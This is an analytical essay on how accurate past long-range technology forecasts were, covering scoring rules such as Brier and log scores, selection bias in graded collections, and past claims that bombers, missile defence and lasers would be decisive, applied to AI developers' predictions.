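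Mullins also draws too strong a conclusion from the main test. He tested whether each forecasting method did significantly worse than a guess, found that none did, and concluded that they all did better. But failing to show that a method is worse than a guess doesn't show that it is better. If a coin lands heads four times in ten, the result isn't significant evidence of a bias against heads, but it doesn't show a bias towards heads either. Most of the methods with enough forecasts to judge did beat 21% comfortably, but the experts scored only 17%.

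### Scoring stated probabilities

Counting hits and misses is a crude way to grade forecasts given as probabilities. A forecaster who gives several predictions a 65% chance each expects about a third of them to be wrong, so one miss shouldn't count as a complete failure.

The most common alternative is the *Brier score*. The grader records the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, subtracts this from the stated probability and squares the result. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

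Redwood Research's reading of Amodei's claim implied that he gave it about a 65% chance of coming true within six months. On the fairest reading, it did not come true in that time. His Brier score would be 0.65 squared, or 0.42. A sceptic who had said 30% would score 0.30 squared, or 0.09. If the prediction had come true, Amodei would have scored 0.12 and the sceptic 0.49.

The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Amodei would have given 35% to the outcome that occurred and the sceptic 70%. In base 2, which measures the score in bits, their scores are −1.51 and −0.51, where higher is better. The difference is exactly one bit because 70% is twice 35%. An observer who had trusted the two forecasters equally should now think the sceptic twice as likely as Amodei to have the better model of AI progress. That is a modest change, and the observer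 would need several more such results to justify much confidence.

A forecaster who gives a 100% chance to an event that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 1 for that forecast. This is the worst possible score, but other accurate forecasts can still improve the forecaster's average. Under the log score, the same forecast gets minus infinity, and the average stays at minus infinity however accurate the other forecasts are.

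Both scores reward honesty, which not every scoring rule does. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 65% chance, and the grader measures the distance between the stated probability and the outcome. Saying 65% gives an expected error of 0.46, but saying 100% gives 0.35, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating. Under the Brier score, saying 65% gives an expected 0.23 and saying 100% gives 0.35, so exaggerating worsens the expected score.

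Few old forecasts can be scored like this. Morgan (2018) observes in *Uncertainty in long-run forecasts of quantities* that predictions are often single best estimates with no indication of uncertainty. Open Philanthropy attaches probabilities to predictions about its own grants, and Prieto (2022) graded them with Brier scores in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*. But most AI developers' claims look more like the forecasts Morgan describes, so a grader has to infer a probability, as Redwood did, or record only whether each prediction came true.

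### Muehlhauser's doubts about old forecasts

Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's study to learn how reliable long-range forecasts are. After reading it, he thought nobody should draw major conclusions from it.

Muehlhauser also objects that Mullins treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, though many were not. In the notes to his Open Philanthropy post, he cites a 1975 forecast that NASA would have a particular set of large antennas at three sites in 1985. NASA already had them in 1972, so the graders recorded a miss with an error of 13 years, although the forecast may well have described 1985 correctly. Another forecast, from 1978, said that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would have jobs in 1990, and the true figure was 58.5%. The graders counted this as a miss too, because the rate had reached 55% in 1985, slightly too early for the hit window.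 An error of about three percentage points after twelve years looks more like a near hit.

The same method also favored other forecasts, such as one that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. That forecast describes no event that could be dated, so comparing it with randomly guessed dates is meaningless. Muehlhauser finds the study's 21% guess unconvincing for this reason. A grader can avoid the problem by sorting forecasts before scoring them, because forecasts of when an event will happen, what value a quantity will have in a given year, and that nothing will change each need a different test.

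Muehlhauser's other doubts apply to nearly every study of old forecasts. Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. The RAND survey predicted a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out in the Open Philanthropy post that the growth of the internet could make this true in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. A grader who knows about the internet will also find it hard to read those words as someone in 1964 would have.

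Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. Someone predicted in 1980 that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but Mullins's team found sources only for other years.

Results are harder to interpret when the predictions lack probabilities. A forecaster whose predictions come true half the time is very well calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, but seriously overconfident if they gave each one a 90% chance. Their average Brier score would be 0.25 in the first case and 0.41 in the second.

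But a good score may only mean that the questions were easy. Someone who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads is perfectly calibrated but provides no new information. Muehlhauser would like to compare old forecasts with a simple alternative from the same period, such as a poll of educated people or a continuation of the existing trend, but these rarely exist for the same questions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock solved this problem in his tournaments by writing the questions himself. If a question had three possible answers, such as whether a country's borders would grow, shrink or stay the same, he knew that a random guess would be right a third of the time.

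Muehlhauser also doubts that many forecasters had strong reasons to be accurate. As far as he could tell, no one connected with even the most prominent long-range studies later checked their forecasts.

It is also hard to work out why some forecasts did better than others. In Mullins's record, 60 of the 61 forecasts by experts came from the 1964 RAND survey, and all 37 forecasts based on one kind of trend analysis came from a single NASA study. The results may therefore depend more on the quality of those two documents, or the difficulty of their subjects, than on the forecasting method.

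The record is still useful despite these strong criticisms. By the study's rule, more than a third of these careful, well-funded forecasts failed even if every unverified one was a hit, and a fifth succeeded even if every unverified one was a miss. Some of the successes were easy and some of the failures were judged harshly, but the results are enough to reject both the view that serious long-range forecasts are almost always right and the view that they are almost always wrong. Mullins also published the forecasts and the evidence for each outcome, so anyone who dislikes the 30% window can grade them again with a different rule. Muehlhauser suggests that this may be the study's main value.

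### How the choice of predictions changes the hit rate

Muehlhauser noticed that people who think long-range forecasting works tend to list prescient forecasts, while people who think it fails tend to list embarrassing ones. Both kinds of list are subject to selection bias.

Imagine an AI executive made 100 predictions over ten years. Sixty were routine predictions in company reports, and 36 of those came true. The other 40 were bold predictions in interviews, and eight of those came true. Four graders could score this record very differently.

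| How the grader chose predictions | Predictions | Hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the company's reports | 60 | 36 | 60% |
| Everything the executive said or wrote | 100 | 44 | 44% |
| What the press covered (20 bold, 5 routine) | 25 | 7 | 28% |
| A list of famous misses | 10 | 0 | 0% |

All of these graders scored the individual predictions correctly. The first two numbers also have reasonable uses. Someone deciding whether to trust the next company report should use 60%, but that figure would be much too generous for the next interview. The press sample is a convenience sample, meaning that the grader used whatever predictions they happened to come across. Its score is low because reporters prefer bold claims.

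Mullins's study resembles the first row because it used whole documents. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) is closer to the second. Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, asked the research firm Arb to grade predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for entertaining stories, so the choice didn't depend on whether their predictions had come true. Arb ignored the fiction and searched 475 files of essays, books and interviews. These covered only about a third of the writers' non-fiction, so the collection still depended partly on what was easy to find.

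A grader can also change the success rate after collecting the predictions, by deciding which ones to count. Arb judged that 23 of Asimov's long-range predictions were right, 29 were wrong and 14 were ambiguous or near misses. Karnofsky leaves out the ambiguous ones and gets 44%. Counting them as failures gives 35%. The same spreadsheet gives 73% for predictions about what technology could do, and 83%, or five out of six, for difficult predictions with a definite date.

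The blogger Dan Luu tried to avoid choosing forecasters himself by starting from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. None of those he could give a percentage scored above 10%. For comparison, he added forecasters whose good records he remembered, and the two he could score got 50% and 100%. Luu says this second method could introduce bias. Because he remembered these forecasters for being right, the gap between the groups doesn't measure how much better they were. The economist Bryan Caplan, who scored 100%, mostly made very cautious predictions by betting against other people's bold ones.

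The score can depend as much on who grades the predictions as on which predictions are chosen. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his predictions came true. A widely repeated version of that figure counts 115 of 147 as correct and another 12 as off by only a year or two. Luu graded the Wikipedia list cited for this claim and got 7%. Volunteers who graded Kurzweil's predictions for another project found slightly more than 10% impossible to decide. *Assessing Kurzweil* concluded that his forecasts were acceptable but his assessment of himself was very poor.

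When several people grade the same prediction, the score depends on how their ratings are combined. Volunteers rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions about 2019 from 1 (true) to 5 (false), and about 12% of the individual ratings were "true". But *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions* reports that only 3 of the 105 predictions come out as true if each prediction's ratings are averaged and rounded to the nearest whole number. Both results can hold because, for example, if one volunteer in ten calls each prediction true and the rest call it false, 10% of the ratings are "true" but none of the predictions are. Graders of other collections have used looser cut-offs. An earlier Open Philanthropy post describes a panel of eight experts who used a similar five-point scale to grade 100 forecasts from 1967, with a forecast counted as accurate if its average was 2 or lower.

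Publishing every verdict lets readers catch mistakes. Arb offered $5 for each entry it corrected. One reader of Karnofsky's post questioned Arb's verdict on Heinlein's 1949 prediction that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". Arb had marked the prediction incorrect, although people first reached orbit twelve years later. Perhaps Arb took "space travel" to mean travel by ordinary passengers.

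A grader can avoid much of this trouble by fixing the list of predictions before the outcomes are known. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel on 1 January 2018, promised to review them every year for 32 years and left the original text unedited. But he chose the predictions and grades them himself. A tournament can remove both problems by giving everyone the same questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 specialists and skilled forecasters gave probabilities for questions about AI, pandemics, climate change and nuclear war. The organisers can now score the first answers.

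## What graded collections of technology forecasts show

Graders of technology forecasts have reported success rates from 14% to 89%. Some of that gap reflects real differences between the forecasts, but much of it comes from which forecasts each grader chose to grade and what they counted as a success.

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what later happened. The predictions were about either new technologies or their effects, and fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Counting only those that had already come true would have given a lower figure.

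In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate these predictions on a five-grade scale, with the top two grades for predictions that had materialised. Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that the experts' average ratings put about 45% of the predictions in those two grades. The experts gave some of their best ratings to satellite broadcasts received at home and "pervasive business use of computers", and some of their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

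Fye and colleagues drew on 300 technology forecasts that Mullins's firm had analysed for the US Department of Defense. They used the same 30% hit window that Mullins later used in her study for Open Philanthropy. Her study covered many subjects. Of the forecasts it verified, 128 were about technology, and 47 of those were hits.

The highest accuracy rates come from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). Kott and Perconti, who then held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, took 81 forecasts about military technology in 2020 from five sources published in the 1990s: a news magazine article, a think tank report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, an Army study and an adventure novel. Ten senior Army scientists judged the forecasts. They counted a forecast as entirely true if, by 2020, anyone in a technologically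 developed country had built and tested the system, offered it for sale or used it, even experimentally. They could also give partial credit.

The average score was 0.76. By Kott and Perconti's two looser measures, 81% of the statements were at least half true, and 89% pointed to areas of research that had advanced and were still active. Their 2025 paper for the NATO Defense College, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, puts accuracy at "76% or better", depending on the definition. This is almost certainly the same result, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence.

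| Study | Forecasts graded | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled or being fulfilled | Under half |
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | Average expert rating in the top two of five grades | About 45% overall, about 80% in computing and communication |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts up to 10 years ahead | Within 30% of the forecast's length | 38–39% |
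| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts 11 or more years ahead | Within 30% of the forecast's length | 14% |
| Mullins | 128 technology forecasts at least 10 years ahead | Within 30% of the forecast's length | 37% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements about military technology in 2020 | Built and tested, on sale or in use anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

### How much of the spread comes from the rule

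Two teams graded *The Year 2000*, and their results give a rough idea of how much the grading method matters. Albright's panel accepted about 45% of the book's list of 100 forecasts. Mullins's team searched the whole book, checked the outcomes of 32 forecasts and marked 12 of them (38%) as hits.

These rules can give the same forecast opposite grades. For a prediction made in 1967 about the year 2000, Mullins's window ran from about 1990 to 2010. If the technology appeared in 1975, Albright's panel could count it as a success, but Mullins would count it as a miss because it came too early. If it appeared in 2005, it would be a hit for Mullins and a failure for Albright. Such disagreements partly cancel out, which may be why the totals are close. The totals are also hard to compare because the two teams graded different forecasts. With only 32 cases, chance alone could put Mullins's figure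 anywhere from about 21% to 56%.

Mullins's full record allows a cleaner test because the same forecasts can be graded with and without regard to their dates. Of the 423 forecasts she analysed, 152 (36%) came true within the window and 236 (56%) had come true at some point, so ignoring the date raises the success rate by 20 percentage points.

Kott and Perconti's rule is closer to the looser of these, since they counted a system that appeared in 2001 as much as one that appeared in 2018. Adding 20 percentage points to Mullins's 37% for technology gives 57%, still well short of Kott and Perconti's 76%. Partial credit explains only a little of the remaining gap, because their figures imply that the judges found 56 to 59 of the 81 statements, or roughly 70%, entirely true.

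The choice and wording of the forecasts probably explain more. Kott and Perconti left out statements too vague to judge and removed the caveats from many others. For example, they graded a forecast that a technology might be available by 2020 if research went well as a claim that it would be available by then. Mullins excluded statements with "may" or "could", so this kind of hedged forecast could be graded fully correct in one study and left out of the other.

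Many of the military statements were also easy to satisfy. "A tank munition will be laser-guided" is true if one such munition exists anywhere, whatever its range and however few armies bought it. Kott and Perconti didn't estimate how likely each statement would have seemed in the 1990s, so some of the 76% may come from easy statements. The judges were Army technologists assessing their own field, and Kott and Perconti ran a laboratory that benefits if people believe long-range research planning works. But they had several judges rate each statement independently, and published the full list.

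The scoring rule also affects how many of a futurist's predictions count as true. Rounding the volunteers' average ratings counts 3 of Kurzweil's 105 predictions as true. *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions* counts 8, because it requires only an average below 2. Counting every prediction whose most common rating was "true" gives 14. Even 14 is only 13% of the predictions, so Kurzweil's record isn't good under any of these rules.

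A success rate is therefore hard to apply to a new claim without knowing how forecasts were scored. Kott and Perconti's 76% is a poor starting point for judging whether AI will automate research by March 2028, because it measures whether predicted technologies existed by a date two or three decades away. The 38–39% that Fye and colleagues found for shorter forecasts is more relevant because they tested timing. But under their test, a two-year forecast would be correct only if it was off by no more than about seven months.

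### Trends and expert judgement

In Mullins's study, quantitative trend analysis, which extends measured trends, succeeded in 38 of 80 cases (48%), while expert judgement succeeded in 10 of 61 (16%). If the forecasts were independent, a gap that large would hardly ever arise by chance.

However, the evidence comes from very few documents. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from the 1964 RAND survey, and the high score for trends depends heavily on one document. NASA's *Outlook for Space* provided 28 of the 80 trend forecasts and half of the hits. Without it, the success rate for trends falls to 19 of 52, or 37%. Most of the remaining forecasts are United Nations forecasts of urban population, which have little to do with technology.

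Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of technology forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. Mullins cites earlier research by Carbone and colleagues, who found that quantitative forecasts became less accurate after experts reviewed and adjusted them.

Studies disagree about whether experts are good at predicting which events will eventually happen. Fye and colleagues thought they were, but in Mullins's later study only 19 of 58 expert forecasts (33%) had come true at any time, compared with 52 of 78 quantitative trend forecasts (67%). Wise found that general technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and that expertise in a prediction's specific subject was unrelated to it. These results give little reason to trust a forecast just because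 its author knows the field.

Forecasts based on trends can fail because trends can change. Kott (2019) argues in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* that progress in weapons is regular enough to forecast. He measured the kinetic energy that weapons from longbows to tanks could direct at a target, relative to their weight and the time taken. This doubled about every 60 years until the 1830s and about every 15 years afterwards. An analyst in 1835 who extended the old trend would have expected the measure to double by 1895, but at the new rate it would have grown sixteenfold.

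Kurzweil overestimated how fast life expectancy was rising and wrongly expected the gains to accelerate. In 2001 he wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and that within ten years the gain would exceed one year per year. According to Luu, the actual gain was about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Luu says a plot of life expectancy since 1950 would have shown roughly steady gains that were tending to slow down.

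Anthropic's statement that AI systems in 2027 could do tasks that take a person weeks is also a trend forecast. It is based on repeated measurements and a stated doubling time, which counts in its favour. A grader still has to check whether the measurements are sound and whether there is reason to expect the trend to last. Many other developer claims, such as Musk's dates for superintelligence, don't come with a measured trend and look more like the opinions RAND collected.

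### Why computing forecasts did better

Albright divided the 100 innovations into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with about half or fewer in every other field. He attributes the difference to trends already visible in 1967, when computers were steadily becoming more capable and cheaper. Lower costs also let more people experiment with the technology, which helped keep the trends going.

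Kott and Perconti found a similar gap in military technology. Forecasts about information systems, such as sensors, electronic warfare and command systems, had an average score of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for physical systems, such as guns, armour and vehicles. The difference was statistically significant whether or not half-true statements counted as successes. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though they couldn't explain why from their data.

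Three separate samples therefore agree, which makes this the best-supported finding that bears on AI, though it is easy to overstate. If Albright's 100 forecasts were spread evenly across nine fields, each field would have only about 11, and a different verdict on one would move that field's score by about nine points. Some of the physical forecasts in the military study also contradicted each other. One predicted an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft by 2020, while another predicted that no ground vehicle or aircraft would have one. At most one could be right, so including both held the score down, but there were too few such pairs to explain the whole gap.

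AI is an information technology, and its developers can point to falling computing costs and rising test scores, much as Kahn and Wiener could have done for computers. That is a reason to give claims about AI's technical progress a higher starting probability than claims about, say, new aircraft. But it doesn't justify using Albright's 80%, which covers broad developments over 33 years, because most AI developers predict a particular level of ability within one to three years.

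Forecasters can also understand the trend in computing and still be wrong about what it will lead to. Kurzweil's predictions relied on cheaper and faster computers more than almost anyone's, and Luu scored them at 7%. In 2005 he predicted that by the end of the decade computers would disappear as separate objects, with displays built into people's glasses and electronics woven into their clothes. Computers kept improving, but this change didn't happen by then.

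### Early and late errors

Fye and colleagues found that the dates technology forecasters predicted were too late about as often as too early, and Mullins found the same for long-range forecasts.

But timing errors leave out the 187 of Mullins's 423 predicted events that had not happened. If half of the other 236 came early, only about 118 events, or 28% of the total, arrived ahead of the forecast, and the other 72% came on time, late or not at all. So forecasters were too optimistic much more often than the symmetrical timing errors suggest.

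An average error can be misleading when it covers only the predictions that came true. Two thirds of the events the RAND experts predicted had not happened when Mullins's team checked. Those that did happen typically came six years earlier than the experts expected, which makes the experts look cautious. Some of the events that seem early may also reflect misread forecasts, like the one about bazookas.

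Kott and Perconti also describe a publication on TechCast, a long-running project that forecast when technologies would reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. The project's reported errors for forecasts ten years ahead were +3 and −1 years. That would be a good record for adoption forecasts, but the project apparently relied on expert opinion to decide when a technology had reached 30%.

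This record does not show that sceptics deserve more trust. Wise found no significant difference in accuracy between predictions of change and predictions of no change. Vannevar Bush, who helped design the American system of government research, predicted in 1945 that intercontinental missiles would be impossible for many years. *Futurism's Track Record*, an informal post based on its author's reading of many old predictions, concludes that educated opinion has almost always massively underestimated what would become technically possible.

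Most graded collections can't show whether forecasters missed an important technology, because they include only the predictions that forecasters wrote down. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation of their own study. If analysts in the 1990s had correctly predicted ten weapons but missed the most important one, their score would still be perfect. Similarly, an AI developer could be right about every capability it predicted and still fail to foresee one that mattered more.

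### Technical changes and their effects

Wise found that people predicted the effects of technology significantly less accurately than the technical changes. *Futurism's Track Record* similarly gives the impression that futurists are fairly good at judging what is feasible, often too optimistic about dates, and poor at foreseeing long-term social consequences.

A forecast of a technology's effects can fail in more ways than a forecast of its capability or adoption, because it usually depends on both. Suppose a forecaster gives a technology a 70% chance of existing by 2030, a 60% chance of wide use if it exists, and a 50% chance of reducing employment if it is widely used. The chance that all three happen is 21%, even though each step has at least a 50% chance.

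Luu notes that the futurist Patrick Dixon predicted a large fall in the cost of phone lines and concluded that homes would have many of them. Dixon was roughly right about the cost, but mobile phones and digital services gave people less reason to want several lines. To predict the number of lines, he also needed to know what else households could buy and how they would spend their money.

Mullins's results suggest that economic outcomes are especially hard to predict. Only 17 of 91 forecasts about the economy were hits, compared with 47 of 128 about technology. But most of the economic forecasts weren't about the effects of a technology, and more than half came from scenario exercises, a method that did relatively poorly. Still, AI executives who predict unemployment or rapid growth are making economic forecasts, and their knowledge of AI models helps with only part of the question.

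The highest success rate, 76%, measures whether predicted systems existed, not what effects they had. Kott and Perconti left out impact and rate of adoption because these might depend on whether a war broke out. That is sensible for judging technical forecasts, but it means the 76% can't support a claim that AI will decide wars or replace a profession, even if the claim starts from a very likely technical advance.

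### Is the record respectable?

People who object to taking forecasts about AI seriously often ask, as the economist Tyler Cowen did, how good past thinkers were at predicting the future, if one doesn't select those who are famous for being right. Karnofsky answered that the record of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein looks "fine". Asimov got about half of his long-range predictions right, and many of them were detailed and far from obvious. Clarke's hit rate was similar, though his successes were less impressive. Heinlein's was about 35%, and Karnofsky thought his record was bad.

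The argument depends on how little effort these writers made. They gave no probabilities and little reasoning, and usually looked at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky thinks recent forecasts of transformative AI, which draw on expert surveys and explicit estimates of uncertainty, should be more accurate. Even if they were no more accurate than Asimov's or Heinlein's, he argues, a 35% to 50% chance of such an important change would justify paying attention.

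Karnofsky concedes that no clear standard separates a good hit rate from a bad one. Some of Heinlein's correct predictions were that things like time travel would not happen. Karnofsky also considers the hit rates of 76% from Kott and Perconti and 37% from Mullins, and finds both hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were.

Luu gave futurists low scores, such as 3% for the physicist Michio Kaku, and drew nearly the opposite conclusion from them. He accuses Karnofsky of rounding up in his discussion of Kurzweil by grouping "weakly true" ratings with "true" ones. Luu considers any prediction rated below "true" to be false as written.

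Luu's more useful criticism is of method: he found that poor forecasters tended to apply one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they understood only superficially, and rarely studied their own mistakes. He argues that recent long-range forecasts, including some about AI, make the same errors and then attach probabilities to the result, which doesn't fix a poor underlying model.

*Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions* objects to Luu's all-or-nothing grading. Someone who in 1960 predicted an unlikely event for 2010 was technically wrong if it happened in 2011, but that is a very different mistake from predicting it for 1965 when it still hasn't happened. The objection is fair for long-range forecasts, but weaker for short deadlines that a company or legislature has to plan around.

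Karnofsky and Luu graded different people, so their figures don't directly contradict each other. Karnofsky needs to show only that long-range forecasts are right often enough to deserve attention, and a rate of 35% is enough for that when the stakes are high. But that rate doesn't make a particular date likely, so a reader can accept his whole argument and still think that a developer who promises to have a system that can automate research by 2028 will probably miss the deadline.

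Kahn and Wiener show how overconfident serious forecasters can be. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates behind their list of 100 innovations. Muehlhauser prefers to read this as meaning that they expected about that share of the innovations to come true, but about 45% did. He also considers a milder reading, in which they gave each innovation perhaps a 65% to 90% chance and were still overconfident.

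The book provides a way to choose between these readings. After the main list, Kahn and Wiener added 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". That means odds from 1 to 5 up to 5 to 1, or probabilities from 17% to 83%. If they considered every item on the main list more likely than all of these, they must have given each one more than an 83% chance. A forecaster who gave all 100 main-list items a 92% chance would have an average Brier score of about 0.47, far worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

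### Forecasts by firms about their own products

None of these collections reports how often firms were right about their own products one to three years ahead, which is the kind of forecast AI developers usually make. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, a 2017 paper in *PLOS ONE*, examines the picks of MIT's *Technology Review*, a magazine that covers technologies other people develop. The forecasters in the other studies were mostly futurists, government bodies, research organisations and writers.

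A firm forecasting its own products has advantages over futurists and government reports that should raise its success rate. It has seen its unreleased products and knows its budget. It can also delay other work to meet a date, or release a weaker product and call the promise fulfilled. But the firm is also trying to attract customers, investors and staff, who may respond better to an ambitious date than to an accurate one, and this could lower its success rate. Old success rates for futurists and government reports reflect less of both the inside knowledge and the sales motive.

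The closest evidence about insiders is Luu's discussion of Microsoft. Memos by Bill Gates and other executives from the 1990s became public through a legal case against the company. Luu considers the memos uncannily accurate about which technologies would matter, including the web browser's potential to become more important than any operating system. He attributes their accuracy to the executives' detailed technical knowledge and the information they got through the company.

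But the memos can't be used to estimate a base rate, because their timeframes were too vague for Luu to score and he chose them because he remembered them as good. Executives also wrote them to guide colleagues, who would suffer if the analysis was wrong, whereas AI developers make their claims in public and may also use them as advertising. Microsoft's later leaders still made mistakes despite their inside knowledge. Steve Ballmer, who succeeded Gates as chief executive, said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market.

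Fye and colleagues provide the closest comparison on timing, with a success rate of 38–39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead. Applying that rate to an AI company's two-year claim assumes that the company's inside knowledge and its incentive to exaggerate roughly cancel out. They might, but these collections contain no test of that assumption.

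## Claims that a new weapon would decide wars

A weapon can work as designed and still make little difference to a war, so judging a claim that it will be decisive requires a different record from Kott and Perconti's.

If engineers promise an interceptor that destroys nine out of ten incoming nuclear warheads and deliver it on time, their technical forecast was correct. But 100 of every 1,000 warheads fired would still get through, and the enemy could build more. The defender also needs enough interceptors, which depends on their cost, and a sound plan for using them (doctrine). The enemy's response may be the hardest part to forecast, since the enemy has a strong incentive to find one.

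The outcome is also harder to judge. A test can show whether a laser can destroy a drone, but to decide whether a weapon won a war, historians have to estimate how the war would have gone without it, and they can disagree about that for generations.

### Bombers between the wars

The Italian general Giulio Douhet argued in his 1921 book *The Command of the Air* that fleets of bombers would attack cities with explosives, fire and gas, that almost nothing could stop them, and that terrified civilians would soon force their governments to make peace. Roads to the Great War (2025) quotes the historian Tami Davis Biddle, who notes that many people assumed future air attacks would use gas.

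Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister who was again in the cabinet, told the House of Commons on 10 November 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". In the longer passage that Speakola reproduces, he made several claims that should be judged separately. He said that no power on earth could protect ordinary people from bombing, and that an enemy could bomb any town within reach of an airfield in the first five minutes of a war, on a scale inconceivable in the previous war. He also assumed that someone's morale would shatter when he asked whose would shatter quickest.

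Baldwin was partly right that people could not be protected from bombers. Enough bombers got through in the Second World War to kill tens of thousands of British civilians and far more Germans. But defences improved more than he expected, and radar helped British fighters find German aircraft in 1940. According to a 1933 newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, Winston Churchill complained that Baldwin's speech had caused alarm without offering a solution, and he urged Britain to concentrate on air defence.

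Baldwin's warning about the first five minutes of a war described what aircraft could do, but Germany did not begin its sustained bombing of London until September 1940, a year after Britain entered the war.

He was wrong about morale. German bombing did great damage to British cities but came nowhere near destroying Britain's morale or manufacturing, according to the encyclopedia article *The bomber will always get through*. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a large official study, found that the much heavier bombing of Germany lowered morale but that people kept working while they had the means. German arms production rose until the middle of 1944.

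Yet the same survey concluded in 1945 that Allied air power had been decisive in western Europe. It gave much of the credit to attacks on oil and transport late in the war, after longer-range escort fighters had worn down the German air force. Historians still disagree about how much the bombing contributed compared with the fighting on the Eastern Front. Even if the survey was right, bombers helped to win slowly, by wrecking the German economy, while Douhet had predicted a quick victory through panic. Grading his forecast only on whether air power mattered would wrongly count it as correct.

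A postwar British study, described in the encyclopedia article, concluded that the bomber would not always get through. It considered bombers that would meet an average of six defensive missiles, each with a 75% chance of destroying its target. If each shot is independent, a bomber that meets six missiles has about one chance in 4,000 of surviving.

People now quote Baldwin's sentence as an example of exaggerated faith in air power, which is a little unfair to him, because he was warning about the bomber in a debate on disarmament. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2008) calls the speech one of the most misunderstood of all famous speeches. Airminded's *It’s that quote again — II* (2019), a post on a blog about the history of air power, reports that the British press of the 1930s seldom quoted the line. A record built from well-known quotations will therefore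 contain the ones that later writers found useful, which may not be the ones that influenced people when they were new.

### Missile defence, rail guns and lasers

Lin collects more recent claims, mostly about American weapons.

| Weapon | The claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nike-X missile defence | Army Secretary Stanley Resor, 1966: engineers had solved all the major problems | The Army opened one site of a successor system in 1975 and closed it within months |
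| Strategic Defense Initiative | President Ronald Reagan, 1983: American technology could counter Soviet missiles | The Pentagon spent tens of billions of dollars and deployed no weapons from the programme |
| Naval rail gun | Chris Hughes of the contractor BAE Systems, 2016: it could "revolutionize naval warfare" | The Navy cancelled it in 2021 after fifteen years and about $500 million |
| Airborne laser | Air Force Secretary Sheila Widnall, 1990s: it might rank with the atomic bomb and the jet engine | The Pentagon mothballed it in 2011 |
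| Hypersonic missiles | US Army, 2025: a "game-changing capability" | Russia has used its own versions in Ukraine without decisive results |

Resor was talking about engineering, and he was less wrong than the outcome suggests. Nike-X combined two types of nuclear-armed interceptor, one long-range and one short-range, with a new kind of radar. In 1969 the Nixon administration turned its successor into Safeguard, a system for protecting American missile silos. *NSC Discussion of SAFEGUARD* (Spiers, 1970), a State Department memo, described a plan for 12 sites. The Army deployed only one, in North Dakota, and shut it down because it cost too much and probably couldn't cope with a large attack. A 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union also limited such defences, so the programme did not fail for technical reasons alone.

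Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was far more ambitious. It aimed to shield the whole country with weapons on the ground and in space. In a speech on 23 March 1983, quoted in Military Strategy Magazine, Reagan asked Americans to rely on the technological strengths that had built their industry. Caspar Weinberger, his defence secretary, argued that the goal was so desirable that the country would solve any problems. That was a good reason to look for solutions, but not evidence that they existed. The technical claim for SDI also failed, unlike the one for Nike-X, and in 1993 the Pentagon shifted the programme towards defence against shorter-range missiles.

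The rail gun needed so much electricity that it could fire only slowly, and the Navy saw alternatives maturing, including hypersonic missiles and lasers. Lin thinks people have oversold those two technologies too.

Widnall had said only that it was "possible" the airborne laser belonged among the great military inventions. Under Mullins's rules for extracting forecasts, her remark wouldn't count as one. The weapon was a chemical laser in a modified Boeing 747, designed to destroy ballistic missiles soon after launch. Robert Gates, defence secretary until 2011, objected that the plan required a fleet of 747s to circle slowly inside enemy airspace until a missile was fired, a problem that even a perfect laser would not have solved.

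Lin wrote in spring 2026 that no country had yet documented a battlefield kill with a laser, but that was probably already out of date. In May 2025 Israel's defence ministry announced that its air force had used prototype lasers to shoot down enemy drones. The ministry helped develop the system, so this isn't independent confirmation, but a grader should no longer treat combat lasers as only a promise. Shooting down drones is much less than the revolution American officials predicted. POGO's *The Bunker* (2026), a newsletter from a group that monitors government waste, argues that after decades and billions of dollars American lasers are still neither cheap nor effective.

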